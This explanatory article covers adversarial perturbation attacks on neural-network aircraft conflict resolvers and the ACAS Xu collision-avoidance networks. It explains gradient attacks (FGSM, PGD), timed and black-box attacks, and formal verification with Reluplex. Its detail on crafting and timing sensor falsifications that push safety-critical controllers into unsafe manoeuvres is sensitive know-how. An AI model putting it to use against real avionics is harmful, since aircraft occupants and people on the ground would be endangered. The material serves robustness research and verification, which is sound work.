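# Adversarial perturbation attacks on learned aircraft collision and conflict avoidance

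## What do learned avoidance systems observe, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

Learned aircraft avoidance systems use a neural network to choose the manoeuvres that keep aircraft apart. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples or simulated flights. In an adversarial perturbation attack, an attacker feeds the network slightly false numbers about the aircraft around it, choosing the errors so that the network selects a worse manoeuvre than it would have from the true numbers. The research concerns two kinds of network, both still prototypes. One kind learns by trial and error in a simulator, which is called reinforcement learning. The other imitates the decision tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft.

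### Two tasks on different time scales

In conflict resolution, a controller or a program called a resolver looks minutes ahead for a conflict, which is a predicted breach of the minimum separation between two aircraft. For en-route traffic, that minimum is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 ft vertically. The controller or resolver then changes an aircraft's heading, speed or altitude early enough to prevent the breach. Two airliners 5 nautical miles apart and flying head-on at 450 knots each are only 20 seconds from meeting.

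Collision avoidance takes over when separation has failed or is about to fail. Its narrower aim is to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), an encounter closer than 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The onboard equipment works independently of air traffic control, usually within the last minute or so. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built two open-source research systems of this kind. The one that commands climbs and descents covers the last 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the one that commands turns covers the last 80 seconds before they lose vertical separation.

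*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) covers conflict resolution and collision avoidance under one heading but describes them separately. The difference matters when judging an attack. If a conflict resolver chooses badly, collision avoidance can still act, but if collision avoidance fails, there is little left except a pilot seeing the other aircraft or a remote pilot noticing it on a screen.

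### A resolver trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent receives an observation and selects an action. The simulator then moves all the aircraft forward one time step and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. This loop repeats until the flight ends. Over thousands of flights, the training procedure adjusts the agent to increase its total reward.

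Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, give a compact example. Their agent steers one aircraft across a flat, two-dimensional airspace towards a random target, while between 3 and 25 other aircraft fly fixed routes at constant speed. At each step the agent observes 20 numbers:

- the position (x and y) and velocity (x and y) of each of the three nearest aircraft, which makes 12 numbers
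- its own position and velocity in the same form, plus its speed and its heading, which makes 6
- the position of the target, which makes 2

It can accelerate, slow down or hold speed, and combine each of these with a left turn, a right turn or no turn, which gives nine actions. It receives +1 for reaching the target, −1 for a collision (here an NMAC), −0.5 for a conflict and −0.0001 for every other step. Wang and colleagues use "conflict" for an actual loss of separation, not a predicted one. A flight lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the step penalties add up to at most a tenth of the collision penalty, and the reward favours taking a detour over risking a collision or conflict.

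The rule by which an agent turns observations into actions is its policy. Many agents derive the policy from Q-values. The Q-value of an action a in a situation s is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here E stands for the expected value, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The agent computes one Q-value for each action and takes the action with the highest. During training each experience nudges the estimate:

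Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward just received, s' is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a' available there. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. With 20 continuous inputs, there are too many situations to store the Q-values in a table, so a neural network (a "deep Q-network") computes them, and the update changes the network's weights instead of a table entry.

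Wang and colleagues train two such networks, one to estimate an action's value for reaching the target and the other to estimate its value for safety. Their agent discards every action whose safety value falls below a threshold, then takes the remaining action with the highest sum of the two values. Other resolvers use a network that outputs the action directly, or a probability for each action, instead of Q-values. In all these designs, the decision comes from network outputs that anyone with the weights can differentiate with respect to the observation.

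An observation can also differ from the true state of the airspace. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) base their formal account on this difference in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of attacks on reinforcement learning agents. In a simulator, as in real flight, the aircraft's motion depends on the true state, but the policy receives only the observation. Falsifying the observation therefore alters the flight only if it changes the agent's action.

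### The ACAS Xu tables and networks

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which researchers developed to follow TCAS, the collision avoidance equipment now mandatory on large commercial aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the part of ACAS Xu that issues turns. This part originally used a large table of scores, not a neural network, to make its decisions.

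Designers compute such a table by dynamic programming. They divide all possible encounters into a grid of discrete states. They write down a reward R(s, a) that penalises NMACs heavily, and needless alerts and reversals of advice more lightly. They also write down a model T(s' | s, a), the probability that the encounter moves from state s to state s' in the next second if the ownship (the aircraft under protection) follows advisory a. In the turning system of Julian and Kochenderfer, for instance, each aircraft turns at its average expected rate with probability 0.5 and at either extreme with probability 0.25. All scores start at zero, and the computer sweeps through the grid and updates each one:

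Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ·Σ T(s' | s, a)·max Q(s', a')

The sum runs over every possible next state s'. After enough sweeps the scores settle, and the best advisory in any state is the one with the highest score.

Seven quantities define a state. The table gives their ranges from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a method for proving properties of neural networks and tested it on ACAS Xu.

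| Quantity | Symbol | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Range from ownship to intruder | ρ | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| Angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | θ | −180° to 180° |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | ψ | −180° to 180° |
| Speed of the ownship | v_own | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Speed of the intruder | v_int | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Time until loss of vertical separation | τ | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 s |
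| Previous advisory | a_prev | one of the five advisories |

The five advisories are "clear of conflict", "weak left" and "weak right" (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and "strong left" and "strong right" (3 degrees per second). The designers included the previous advisory as an input to keep the advice consistent from one second to the next.

Dynamic programming produces a score table of hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning the grid where scores vary smoothly still leaves 120 million states with five scores each, or over 2 GB, and Julian and colleagues put the comfortable limit for older certified avionics at under 120 MB. They therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. A single large network needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as the table to give an answer. To recover the speed, they split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the nine values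 of τ and the five previous advisories. Each takes the five remaining quantities as inputs and returns five scores. Together they fit in less than 3 MB, roughly a thousandth of the size of the thinned table. The public set that Katz and colleagues analysed is similar but not identical. Its networks each have six hidden layers of 50 units, while Julian and colleagues report 45 units per layer for theirs.

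In supervised training, each network scores the five advisories for a state from the table, and the procedure adjusts the network's weights to bring its scores closer to the table's. Plain squared error worked poorly as the measure to minimise, because in many states the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores and a tiny error swaps them. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised an error more when it undervalued the best advisory or overvalued one of the others. The share of turn advisories that a network preserved rose from 72–74% to 90–94%. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of 45 networks had an NMAC probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table.

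The ACAS Xu networks are not reinforcement learning agents, although both kinds of system use Q-values. A reinforcement learning agent learns from the situations its own actions lead to. The ACAS Xu table is computed from outcome probabilities that its designers supply in advance, and the networks learn to imitate the table. Razzaghi and colleagues count value iteration, the kind of dynamic programming used to compute the table, as "model-based" reinforcement learning, but that label hardly fits the networks, even if it could cover the table.

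Several details of ACAS Xu affect how to interpret an attack on it. The table rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point, so its scores stay flat within a cell and jump at the edges. A network is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere, and standard attack methods exploit that slope. The full ACAS Xu design also passes sensor measurements through a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a state from noisy data, and chooses the advisory with the best weighted score over several plausible states. An analysis that feeds a single state to a single network omits this averaging. The sign of the scores also differs between publications. Julian and colleagues treat the highest score as best, but in the public networks the lowest score is best.

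### Perturbations, budgets and norms

Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019), in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, describe adversarial attacks as small changes to a network's inputs that lead to unsafe outputs, and name them as an open problem for aircraft software. To make "small" precise, researchers fix a perturbation budget, written ε. If x is the true observation and x' the falsified one, the attacker must keep

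‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The double bars with the infinity sign denote the maximum norm, the largest change to any single number in the list. An attacker may change every input at once, as long as no change exceeds ε. Other norms exist, such as one that counts the changed inputs, but Wang and colleagues call maximum-norm perturbations of observations the most common setting for testing reinforcement learning agents.

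A budget has no unit because engineers usually rescale the inputs before training. Julian and colleagues scale each input so that its range has length 1. With this scaling and the ranges in the table above, ε = 0.01 would permit an error of about 608 ft in the distance to the intruder, 3.6 degrees in each angle and 11 or 12 ft/s in each speed. The distance error is larger than the 500 ft that defines an NMAC, so a numerically small budget can permit a large physical error.

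Katz and colleagues use the same norm to define local robustness. A network is locally robust at x for a given budget if it picks the same best advisory for every x' that the budget allows. This definition measures consistency, not safety. As Ren and colleagues point out, only a network that gives one answer everywhere could be robust at every point. Any useful avoidance system has boundaries where "clear of conflict" changes to "weak left", and close to such a boundary even a tiny perturbation changes the advisory. Often the change is harmless, since the two advisories score almost equally there. To find out whether a changed advisory is dangerous, an analyst has to follow the encounter in closed loop, with each manoeuvre affecting the next observation.

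### Computing a perturbation with FGSM and PGD

Trying perturbations at random is inefficient. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient, a list that states, for each input, how strongly and in which direction a small change would affect the output. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, uses it in a single step:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

In this formula, x is the true observation, x_adv the falsified one and ε the budget. J is a loss, a number the attacker wants to increase. In Wang and colleagues' version, J is small when the network scores its current best action well above the others, and grows as that gap narrows. The symbol ∇ₓJ is the gradient of J with respect to the observation, and "sign" replaces each entry by +1 or −1 (or 0 where the entry is zero). Every input with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises J.

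For small changes, J rises by approximately g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where gᵢ is the gradient for input i and δᵢ is the change to that input. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when each δᵢ equals ε with the sign of gᵢ, so the method needs only the signs of the gradients, not their sizes. The total rise is then ε·(|g₁| + |g₂| + …), with every change adding to J. Random sensor noise seldom has this effect. With 20 inputs, random signs would all match the gradient's about once in a million tries.

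The attacker can also target a particular action, such as a left turn into the intruder. J then measures how far the network's output is from that action, and the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it to move the output closer.

FGSM relies on the slope at a single point, and a network's slope changes as the observation moves. Projected gradient descent, PGD, recomputes it after each of many small steps. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), a paper on keeping drones apart, writes the iteration in this form:

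Φₙ₊₁ = Proj[ Φₙ + (ε/N)·sign(∇L) ]

Φₙ is the observation after n steps, N is the total number of steps, and ∇L is the gradient at Φₙ of the policy loss L, which takes the place of J. Proj maps the result to the nearest valid observation that lies within ε of the original in every input. N steps of length ε/N from the true observation cannot move any input by more than ε, so Proj only needs to enforce validity. Versions of PGD with longer steps or a random starting point need Proj to enforce both validity and the ε limit.

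Because PGD follows the curve of the loss, it usually finds stronger perturbations than FGSM for the same budget, but it needs more computation. According to Schott and colleagues, FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while PGD takes tens to hundreds. Other methods search for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. Katz and colleagues can approximate its size with a binary search over budgets.

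The budget limits the size of a single falsification. A threat model (the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can change) may also limit how often the attacker interferes, since a flight consists of many decisions. Wang and colleagues add this second limit because an attacker who falsifies every observation is easier to detect.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker changes

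FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which require the network's weights. Schott and colleagues regard this setting as idealised but useful for testing, because it shows how badly a system could behave against a fully informed opponent. It is trivial to assume that an attacker has the weights of the ACAS Xu research networks, because Katz and colleagues put their code and experiments online. It would be much bolder to assume the same access to a commercial product.

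In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the network's weights and has to work from the system's behaviour. The attacker can send the network many slightly different observations and estimate the gradient from its outputs, which takes hundreds to thousands of queries per perturbation, according to Schott and colleagues. The attacker can also train a substitute network to imitate the target, then use FGSM or PGD to find a perturbation that fools the substitute and may also fool the original. A third method is to use reinforcement learning to train a second agent that is rewarded when the first one fails. This training takes a lot of computation, but the trained agent can then produce each perturbation almost instantly.

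Everything above assumes that the attacker falsifies observations. Schott and colleagues distinguish such attacks from ones that change how the environment responds, and the distinction also applies to aircraft. Suppose a resolver correctly observes an intruder on its left and commands a right turn. An attacker who alters actions corrupts that command on its way to the controls, so the aircraft turns less sharply than the resolver intended, or turns left.

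In hostile flying, someone steers the intruder to provoke a collision. This leaves the observation and the command intact, so the resolver receives accurate data about a real danger. Schott and colleagues describe a similar adversary, who changes the speed of surrounding cars in a driving simulator. Designers already allow for some awkward flying. For example, Julian and Kochenderfer's turning system assumes that the intruder may turn at up to 1 degree per second in either direction. An intruder that turns faster is outside the conditions they designed the table for.

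## How do crafted observation errors make a reinforcement learning resolver choose unsafe manoeuvres?

A resolver that picks its highest-scoring manoeuvre can choose the wrong one after a very small change in the scores if the top two were close. How far the scores move depends on both the size and the direction of the observation error. A three-input example shows how much the direction matters.

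### A worked example with three inputs

Suppose a resolver has to choose between a safe turn and flying straight on. Its preference for the turn is the turn's score minus the score for flying on, and this preference depends on three rescaled inputs:

preference = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ + c

Here c is a constant. The resolver turns if the preference is positive and flies on if it is negative. At the true observation the preference is 0.13, so it turns.

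An attacker who can change each input by at most ε = 0.03 lowers all three by the full amount, because all three weights are positive. The preference falls by 0.03 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.18, to −0.05, so the resolver flies straight on. FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, would find the same change, because the weights are the gradient.

Sensor noise of the same size usually does much less. If each input is wrong by 0.03 in a random direction, eight combinations of signs are equally likely:

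| Error in x₁, x₂, x₃ | Change in preference | New preference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | +0.18 | 0.31 | turn |
| +, −, + | +0.12 | 0.25 | turn |
| −, +, + | +0.06 | 0.19 | turn |
| +, +, − | 0 | 0.13 | turn |
| −, −, + | 0 | 0.13 | turn |
| +, −, − | −0.06 | 0.07 | turn |
| −, +, − | −0.12 | 0.01 | turn |
| −, −, − | −0.18 | −0.05 | fly on |

Only the attacker's own pattern changes the decision. In most of the others, the errors partly cancel.

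The cancelling becomes more effective as the number of inputs grows. For n inputs with weights w₁ to wₙ, the two kinds of error shift the preference by these amounts:

- crafted error: ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)
- random error, typical size (one standard deviation): ε·√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

If all the weights are equally large, the crafted shift is √n times the typical random one, or 1.7 times for three inputs and 4.5 times for 20. As inputs are added, the chance of an accidental flip falls much faster than this ratio grows. In the three-input example above, where the margin is 0.13 and the largest possible shift is 0.18, a random error changes the decision about once in eight draws. With 20 equal weights and the same ratio of margin to largest shift, a random error changes the decision only if at least 18 of the 20 signs are harmful, which happens about once in 5,000 draws.

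Equal weights are the attacker's best case. If one input dominates the score, random noise pushes that input the wrong way half the time, so crafting the error gains little. A real network is also not linear, so the sum of weights only approximates its behaviour close to the true observation. A flight also contains hundreds of decisions, so noise has many chances to flip one. Over 316 decisions with this margin and independent errors, the chance that noise flips at least one is about 6%, while the crafted error would flip all of them.

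### The resolver before any attack

Wang and colleagues describe their study as the first to examine how vulnerable a learned air traffic controller is to adversarial perturbations. They use the name SafeDQN-X for the resolver introduced earlier, which has 20 inputs and nine manoeuvres. "Safe" refers to its safety network, which works alongside a goal network. The X means that they trained it with a random number of air routes, each carrying one other aircraft, and let it observe only the three nearest aircraft.

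Three simpler agents served as baselines: DQN, DQN-X and SafeDQN. DQN and DQN-X have a single network that combines safety and progress into one value, while SafeDQN has a separate network for each. DQN and SafeDQN trained with a fixed number of routes and observed every aircraft in the airspace. Each agent then flew the same 1,000 random cases without any attack, 500 with five routes and 500 with ten.

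| Agent | Separate safety network | Collision rate, 5 routes | Collision rate, 10 routes | Conflict rate, 10 routes | Average steps, 10 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | no | 5.2% | 15.0% | 5.52% | 203 |
| SafeDQN | yes | 3.0% | 11.8% | 1.71% | 325 |
| DQN-X | no | 7.0% | 11.8% | 3.69% | 217 |
| SafeDQN-X | yes | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.02% | 316 |

SafeDQN-X was clearly the safest, but its flights were longer, and in 1.8% of the ten-route cases it ran out of its 1,000 steps before reaching the target, which never happened to DQN. Its collision rate of 2.0% still means ten near mid-air collisions in 500 flights. No authority would accept that in real traffic, and Wang and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

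### What the conflict rate counts

Each agent's conflict rate is lower than its collision rate, which seems inconsistent. Two aircraft must lose separation before they come within collision distance, so every flight with a collision should also be a flight with a conflict. Wang and colleagues define the conflict rate only as "loss of separation" and do not give its denominator.

The denominator of the conflict rate can be worked out from the reported average scores. With ten routes, SafeDQN-X reached the target in 96.2% of flights, which earns 0.962 points per flight. Collisions took off 0.020 and step penalties 0.032, which leaves 0.91. The reported average score is 0.50, so conflicts must have subtracted about 0.41 per flight. If the conflict rate of 1.02% were a share of flights, with one penalty of 0.5 in each, conflicts would have subtracted only 0.005.

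The numbers fit much better if the rate is a share of time steps. A rate of 1.02% over 316 steps then gives about 3.2 steps of lost separation per flight, with a penalty of 0.13 each. The same calculation for all four agents, with five and with ten routes, gives 0.12 to 0.13 per step in every case. This consistency makes it very likely that the rate is measured per time step, although the result doesn't match the penalty of 0.5 that Wang and colleagues list in their reward.

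On this reading, the collision rate is the share of flights that end in a near mid-air collision, and the conflict rate is the share of flying time spent too close to another aircraft. With ten routes, DQN spent about 11 steps per flight too close to another aircraft, more than three times as many as SafeDQN-X. An attack can raise the conflict rate without causing any more breaches by keeping the aircraft too close to an intruder for longer.

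### Attacking safety and attacking progress

Because SafeDQN-X has two networks, an attacker can target either one. In a safety-oriented attack, the attacker computes the FGSM perturbation from the safety network alone, to lower the score of the manoeuvre that this network scores highest. A goal-oriented attack does the same with the goal network. In both attacks, both networks then receive the falsified observation.

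An example from Wang and colleagues shows the effect a crafted observation error must have. With another aircraft close by, the goal network gives its highest score to accelerating and turning left, the quickest way to the target. The safety network scores that manoeuvre very low and favours a right turn, away from the target. The agent combines the two networks' scores, then accelerates and holds its heading.

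In that situation, only the left turn's low safety value prevents the agent from choosing it. The agent discards any manoeuvre whose safety value is below a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set at the average of the nine safety values so that at least one manoeuvre always passes. The threshold therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of risk. If a false observation lifts the left turn's safety value above the average, the turn becomes a candidate again, even if other manoeuvres still look safer. The agent then turns towards the other aircraft if the left turn has the highest combined score.

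Wang and colleagues first attacked SafeDQN and SafeDQN-X at every time step with ten routes and a range of budgets. Goal-oriented attacks made flights longer and more likely to run out of time, while safety-oriented attacks hardly affected either measure. Both kinds of attack increased collisions and conflicts. Wang and colleagues plot the rates under attack but don't state the collision rates in the text, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for how dangerous the attacks are in absolute terms.

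They find it particularly interesting, but not surprising, that the goal-oriented attack also increased collisions and conflicts, and they attribute the increase to the longer flights. Flight length could explain the higher collision rate, which is the share of flights with a collision. It explains the higher conflict rate poorly if, as the scores suggest, that rate is the share of time steps spent in conflict. Doubling a flight's length would double both its steps in conflict and its total steps, leaving the rate unchanged unless the additional time takes the aircraft through busier airspace.

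A simpler possibility is that an error computed to mislead the goal network also misleads the safety network, which receives the same falsified observation. Wang and colleagues conclude that their attack can act solely on the chosen target. Their results support this for the safety-oriented attack, which left flight times nearly unchanged, but not for the goal-oriented attack. To distinguish the two explanations, one could give the false observation only to the goal network and the true one to the safety network. If collisions still rose, the longer flights would be the cause.

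### Choosing when to attack

Attacking at every step wastes much of the effort, because in empty airspace almost any manoeuvre is safe. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) introduced the strategically timed attack, which interferes only when the agent's choice matters most. In the paper's experiments, it reduced the agents' reward while interfering a quarter as often as an attack at every step.

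Wang and colleagues adopted this method. To find the important moments, the attacker first converts the Q-values of the nine manoeuvres into probabilities that add up to 1:

π(a) = exp(Q(x, a)) / [ exp(Q(x, a₁)) + … + exp(Q(x, a₉)) ]

The action preference p is the difference between the largest and the smallest of these probabilities:

p(x) = max π(a) − min π(a)

The attacker interferes only when p exceeds a chosen threshold β. A safety-oriented attack uses Q-values from the safety network, and a goal-oriented attack uses those from the goal network.

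If all nine manoeuvres are equally safe, every probability is 1/9, p is zero and the attacker waits. Suppose eight manoeuvres have a safety value of 0 and the ninth, a turn into another aircraft, has −0.9. The eight have a probability of about 0.119 each and the ninth 0.048, so p is 0.07. Even a dangerous situation can therefore produce a small p, so the attacker has to set β low enough for such a value to trigger the attack.

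With ε fixed at 0.03, Wang and colleagues compared this rule with attacks at randomly chosen steps. Random timing was inefficient. The goal-oriented attack, for example, had to falsify more than half of all observations before flights became noticeably longer, presumably because the aircraft could correct its course between attacks. The timed attack matched the collision rate of an attack at every step while falsifying about 25% of observations. Falsifying about 10% was enough to match the conflict rate, the average number of steps and the share of flights that ran out of time. On a flight of 316 steps, the average for SafeDQN-X without an attack, that would be about 79 and 32 false observations.

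Wang and colleagues report that the timed attack did better than a randomly timed one when aimed at safety, but the two performed the same when aimed at progress. This is probably because danger comes in short episodes, while progress to the target depends on the heading throughout the flight.

Even for safety, the rule is fairly crude. It compares the best manoeuvre with the worst, so in the example above it would trigger even though eight of the nine manoeuvres are harmless. The perturbation then pushes the agent away from its best manoeuvre but not towards any particular alternative, so the agent may well choose another safe one. A perturbation targeted at the ninth, unsafe manoeuvre would make better use of the same moment.

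Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also object that rules that attack whenever some score passes a threshold ignore the long-term effect of each interference. This matters for aircraft because a dangerous encounter usually develops over many steps. A few slightly wrong turns, each harmless at the time, could bring the aircraft to a position from which no turn avoids a conflict. The rule would not attack at those early steps, because the manoeuvres have nearly equal safety values and p is therefore small.

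Some attacks plan further ahead. The 2017 *Tactics* paper included an "enchanting attack", which leads the agent step by step to a state the attacker has chosen. For a resolver, that state could be a point on another aircraft's route. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes recent methods that use expected future rewards to guide a whole sequence of perturbations. The 25% that Wang and colleagues found applies to one simple rule, so a better planner might need fewer false observations.

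### Is a stronger resolver more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues also ran the timed attack on all four of their agents. Only SafeDQN-X, the best of them, changed significantly as the attacks became more frequent. They conclude that "a more powerful model is more vulnerable under adversarial attacks". If this were true in general, improving a resolver would make it easier to attack.

The attack takes its timing and direction from the victim's own Q-values. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and use it to explain SafeDQN's result. SafeDQN performed badly even without an attack, so its safety values were presumably inaccurate, and an attacker who relies on them will often interfere at the wrong moment. The gradient may be just as misleading. If the network ranks manoeuvres poorly, pushing it away from its top-ranked manoeuvre could even improve the decision. A weak agent can therefore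 do well in the test because its Q-values misdirect the attack, even if it cannot handle false observations.

Several other differences make the comparison hard to interpret:

- **Type of attack.** The two agents with a safety network faced a safety-oriented attack. DQN and DQN-X have no separate safety values, so the attack on them aimed at their overall values, which include progress to the target.
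- **Starting point.** SafeDQN-X collided in 2.0% of flights before the attack and the others in 11.8% to 15.0%. An agent that rarely collides has more room to get worse. Suppose an attack multiplied its collision rate by five. At 10%, SafeDQN-X would still be safer than any of the other three without an attack.
- **Number of inputs.** SafeDQN observes all ten aircraft, which makes 48 inputs in the format that Wang and colleagues use, compared with 20 for SafeDQN-X. By the arithmetic of the worked example, more inputs should favour the attacker. That SafeDQN nevertheless resisted the timed attack is another hint that the attacker was working from bad information.

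The accuracy of SafeDQN-X's safety values is also doubtful. The safety reward consists only of penalties, so a correct estimate of future safety reward can never be above zero. The network's value is 0.1352 in a state that Wang and colleagues present as safe, and −0.0013 in a dangerous one. It ranks the two states correctly, but the first value is too high. This doesn't hinder the timed attack, because adding the same amount to all nine values leaves p unchanged. The attacker needs only the differences between manoeuvres to be roughly right.

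A fairer test would attack every agent on the same schedule, based for example on the true distance to the nearest aircraft, and compare the final collision rates as well as the increases. That would remove the timing problem but not the misleading gradients. To address those, the attacker could train a separate adversary against each agent and reward it for actual collisions instead of relying on the victim's own estimates.

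Results from outside aviation suggest that trained adversaries could cause more harmful behaviour than earlier attacks. *ATLA robust RL*, the published code for a method that trains such adversaries, reports that earlier strong attacks could make a simulated robot fail to move, while the trained adversary made it move in the opposite direction. An agent that withstands one attack may therefore still fail under a stronger one.

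Accurate, separate safety values help an attacker who can read them, because they show when the aircraft is in danger and which manoeuvre protects it. They also make the resolver easier for people to understand, which was one reason for the design. Wang and colleagues recommend that such controllers be explainable but that their internals stay hidden from users.

### Gradient attacks combined with lost messages

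Observations can also go wrong without an attacker, for example through packet drop, the random loss of data messages. In *Fragility impact of RL based advanced air mobility under gradient attacks*, Panda and Guo (2023) studied drones subject to both gradient attacks and packet drop. They compared drones steered by a safe deep Q-network with drones steered by an ordinary one, measuring conflicts, collisions and fuel consumption under various attack and loss conditions. Measuring fuel is useful because an attack that only forces detours would not show up in the collision count.

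Packet loss and a gradient attack produce different errors. If a message doesn't arrive, the resolver may have to reuse the last one, and the position in it becomes older with every step. For a drone flying at 20 metres per second, three missed updates at one-second intervals produce an error of 60 metres, which can be larger than a small perturbation budget allows. But the old position always lies behind the drone on its track, and the resolver can remove most of the error by extrapolating from the last known velocity, unless the drone has turned in the meantime. The loss also affects only the data about the drone whose message is missing. In Wang and colleagues' attacks, the perturbation could alter all 20 inputs at once, including the resolver's own position and that of its target.

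An experiment needs four sets of flights to separate the effect of the attack from that of packet loss: one with no disturbance, one with only the attack, one with only packet loss, and one with both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these produce 2, 10, 5 and 20 collisions per 100 flights. The attack alone adds 8 collisions, packet loss alone adds 3, and both together add 18, so 7 occur only when the two are combined. Someone who compared only the first and last sets would wrongly attribute all 18 to the attack.

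Lost messages can help or hinder an attacker who falsifies single messages. If each message is lost with probability q and the resolver reuses the last one it received, a false message arrives with probability 1 − q and then stays in use for 1/(1 − q) steps on average. The product of these is one, so each false message causes an average of one false step, whatever the loss rate. However, packet loss bunches the false steps together. Several in a row give the aircraft less opportunity to correct its course, but the attacker computed the error for the first of those steps, and it may no longer point in a harmful direction by the third.

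### Resolvers that choose from a continuous range

All the resolvers above choose from a list of manoeuvres, so an error has no effect until it is large enough to change which one comes first, and then the effect is abrupt. The network in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) instead outputs three continuous numbers, which a path planner uses to bend the drone's route around an obstacle. The network observes the relative positions of the goal and the nearest moving obstacle, and that obstacle's velocity. The attacker follows the sign of the gradient here too, but computes it from the loss that the network minimises in training, since there is no list of Q-values to reorder. Because the outputs are continuous, a small observation error typically bends the route slightly more or less.

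The consequences can be milder. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, one attack shifts a drone's perceived position away from nearby obstacles, so that they seem farther off than they are. This mainly caused poor route choices and unnecessary detours, and the missions seldom failed outright. Because a count of completed missions would have missed most of the effect, the study also compares the smallest clearance the drone perceived during the flight with the actual minimum.

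## How easily can the ACAS Xu neural network be pushed into a wrong advisory?

Gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD can miss harmful observation errors. The ACAS Xu networks allow a stricter test because they are small, with five inputs and 300 hidden units each. A program called a solver can check every observation within a set error limit and either find one that changes the advisory or prove that none exists.

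### Searching every observation within a budget

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum z of the values in the layer before it and passes on

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

This function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A unit with positive z is active and outputs z, while a unit with negative z is inactive and outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear formula. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear equations and inequalities, can then quickly determine whether some observation within the budget makes "weak left" score better than "clear of conflict".

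But the pattern depends on the observation, and 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* includes a proof that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The Reluplex solver gets past most of the patterns by putting off the choice between active and inactive. It stores two numbers for each unit, the sum going in and the value coming out, and lets them disagree for a while. The search then runs as follows:

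1. If any number lies outside its permitted limits, the solver moves it inside and adjusts others so that the linear equations still hold.
2. Once all the limits hold, it looks for a unit whose outgoing value isn't max(0, z) and repairs it.
3. If the same unit has needed five repairs, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.
4. Throughout, it tightens the limits. If they show that a unit's sum can only be positive, the unit is active in every remaining solution and needs no split.

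The search ends when everything is consistent, which yields an example, or when every case has led to a contradiction, which proves that no example exists.

The paper demonstrates this on a tiny network with one input x and two hidden units, one of which receives x and the other −x. The output is the sum of the two units. The solver checks whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0, so the output is too low and the solver raises it to 0.5. To keep the equations true, it also raises the first unit's outgoing value to 0.5. That unit's incoming sum is still 0, so the solver raises it to match, which makes x equal 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5 and correctly passes on 0, so the solver has found a solution without any splits.

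On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others. A small perturbation budget makes the search easier, because most units stay active or stay inactive across all the allowed inputs. The solver uses floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. Katz and colleagues monitored the error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully guarantee the proofs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the algorithm to verify convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

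### Robustness at five points

To check local robustness at a point, the solver looks for an observation within the budget at which any of the other four advisories scores best. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues ran the check on one of the 45 networks, at five arbitrary points and with five budgets:

| Point | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robust | robust | can change | can change | can change |
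| 2 | robust | robust | robust | robust | robust |
| 3 | robust | robust | robust | robust | robust |
| 4 | robust | robust | can change | can change | can change |
| 5 | robust | robust | robust | robust | robust |

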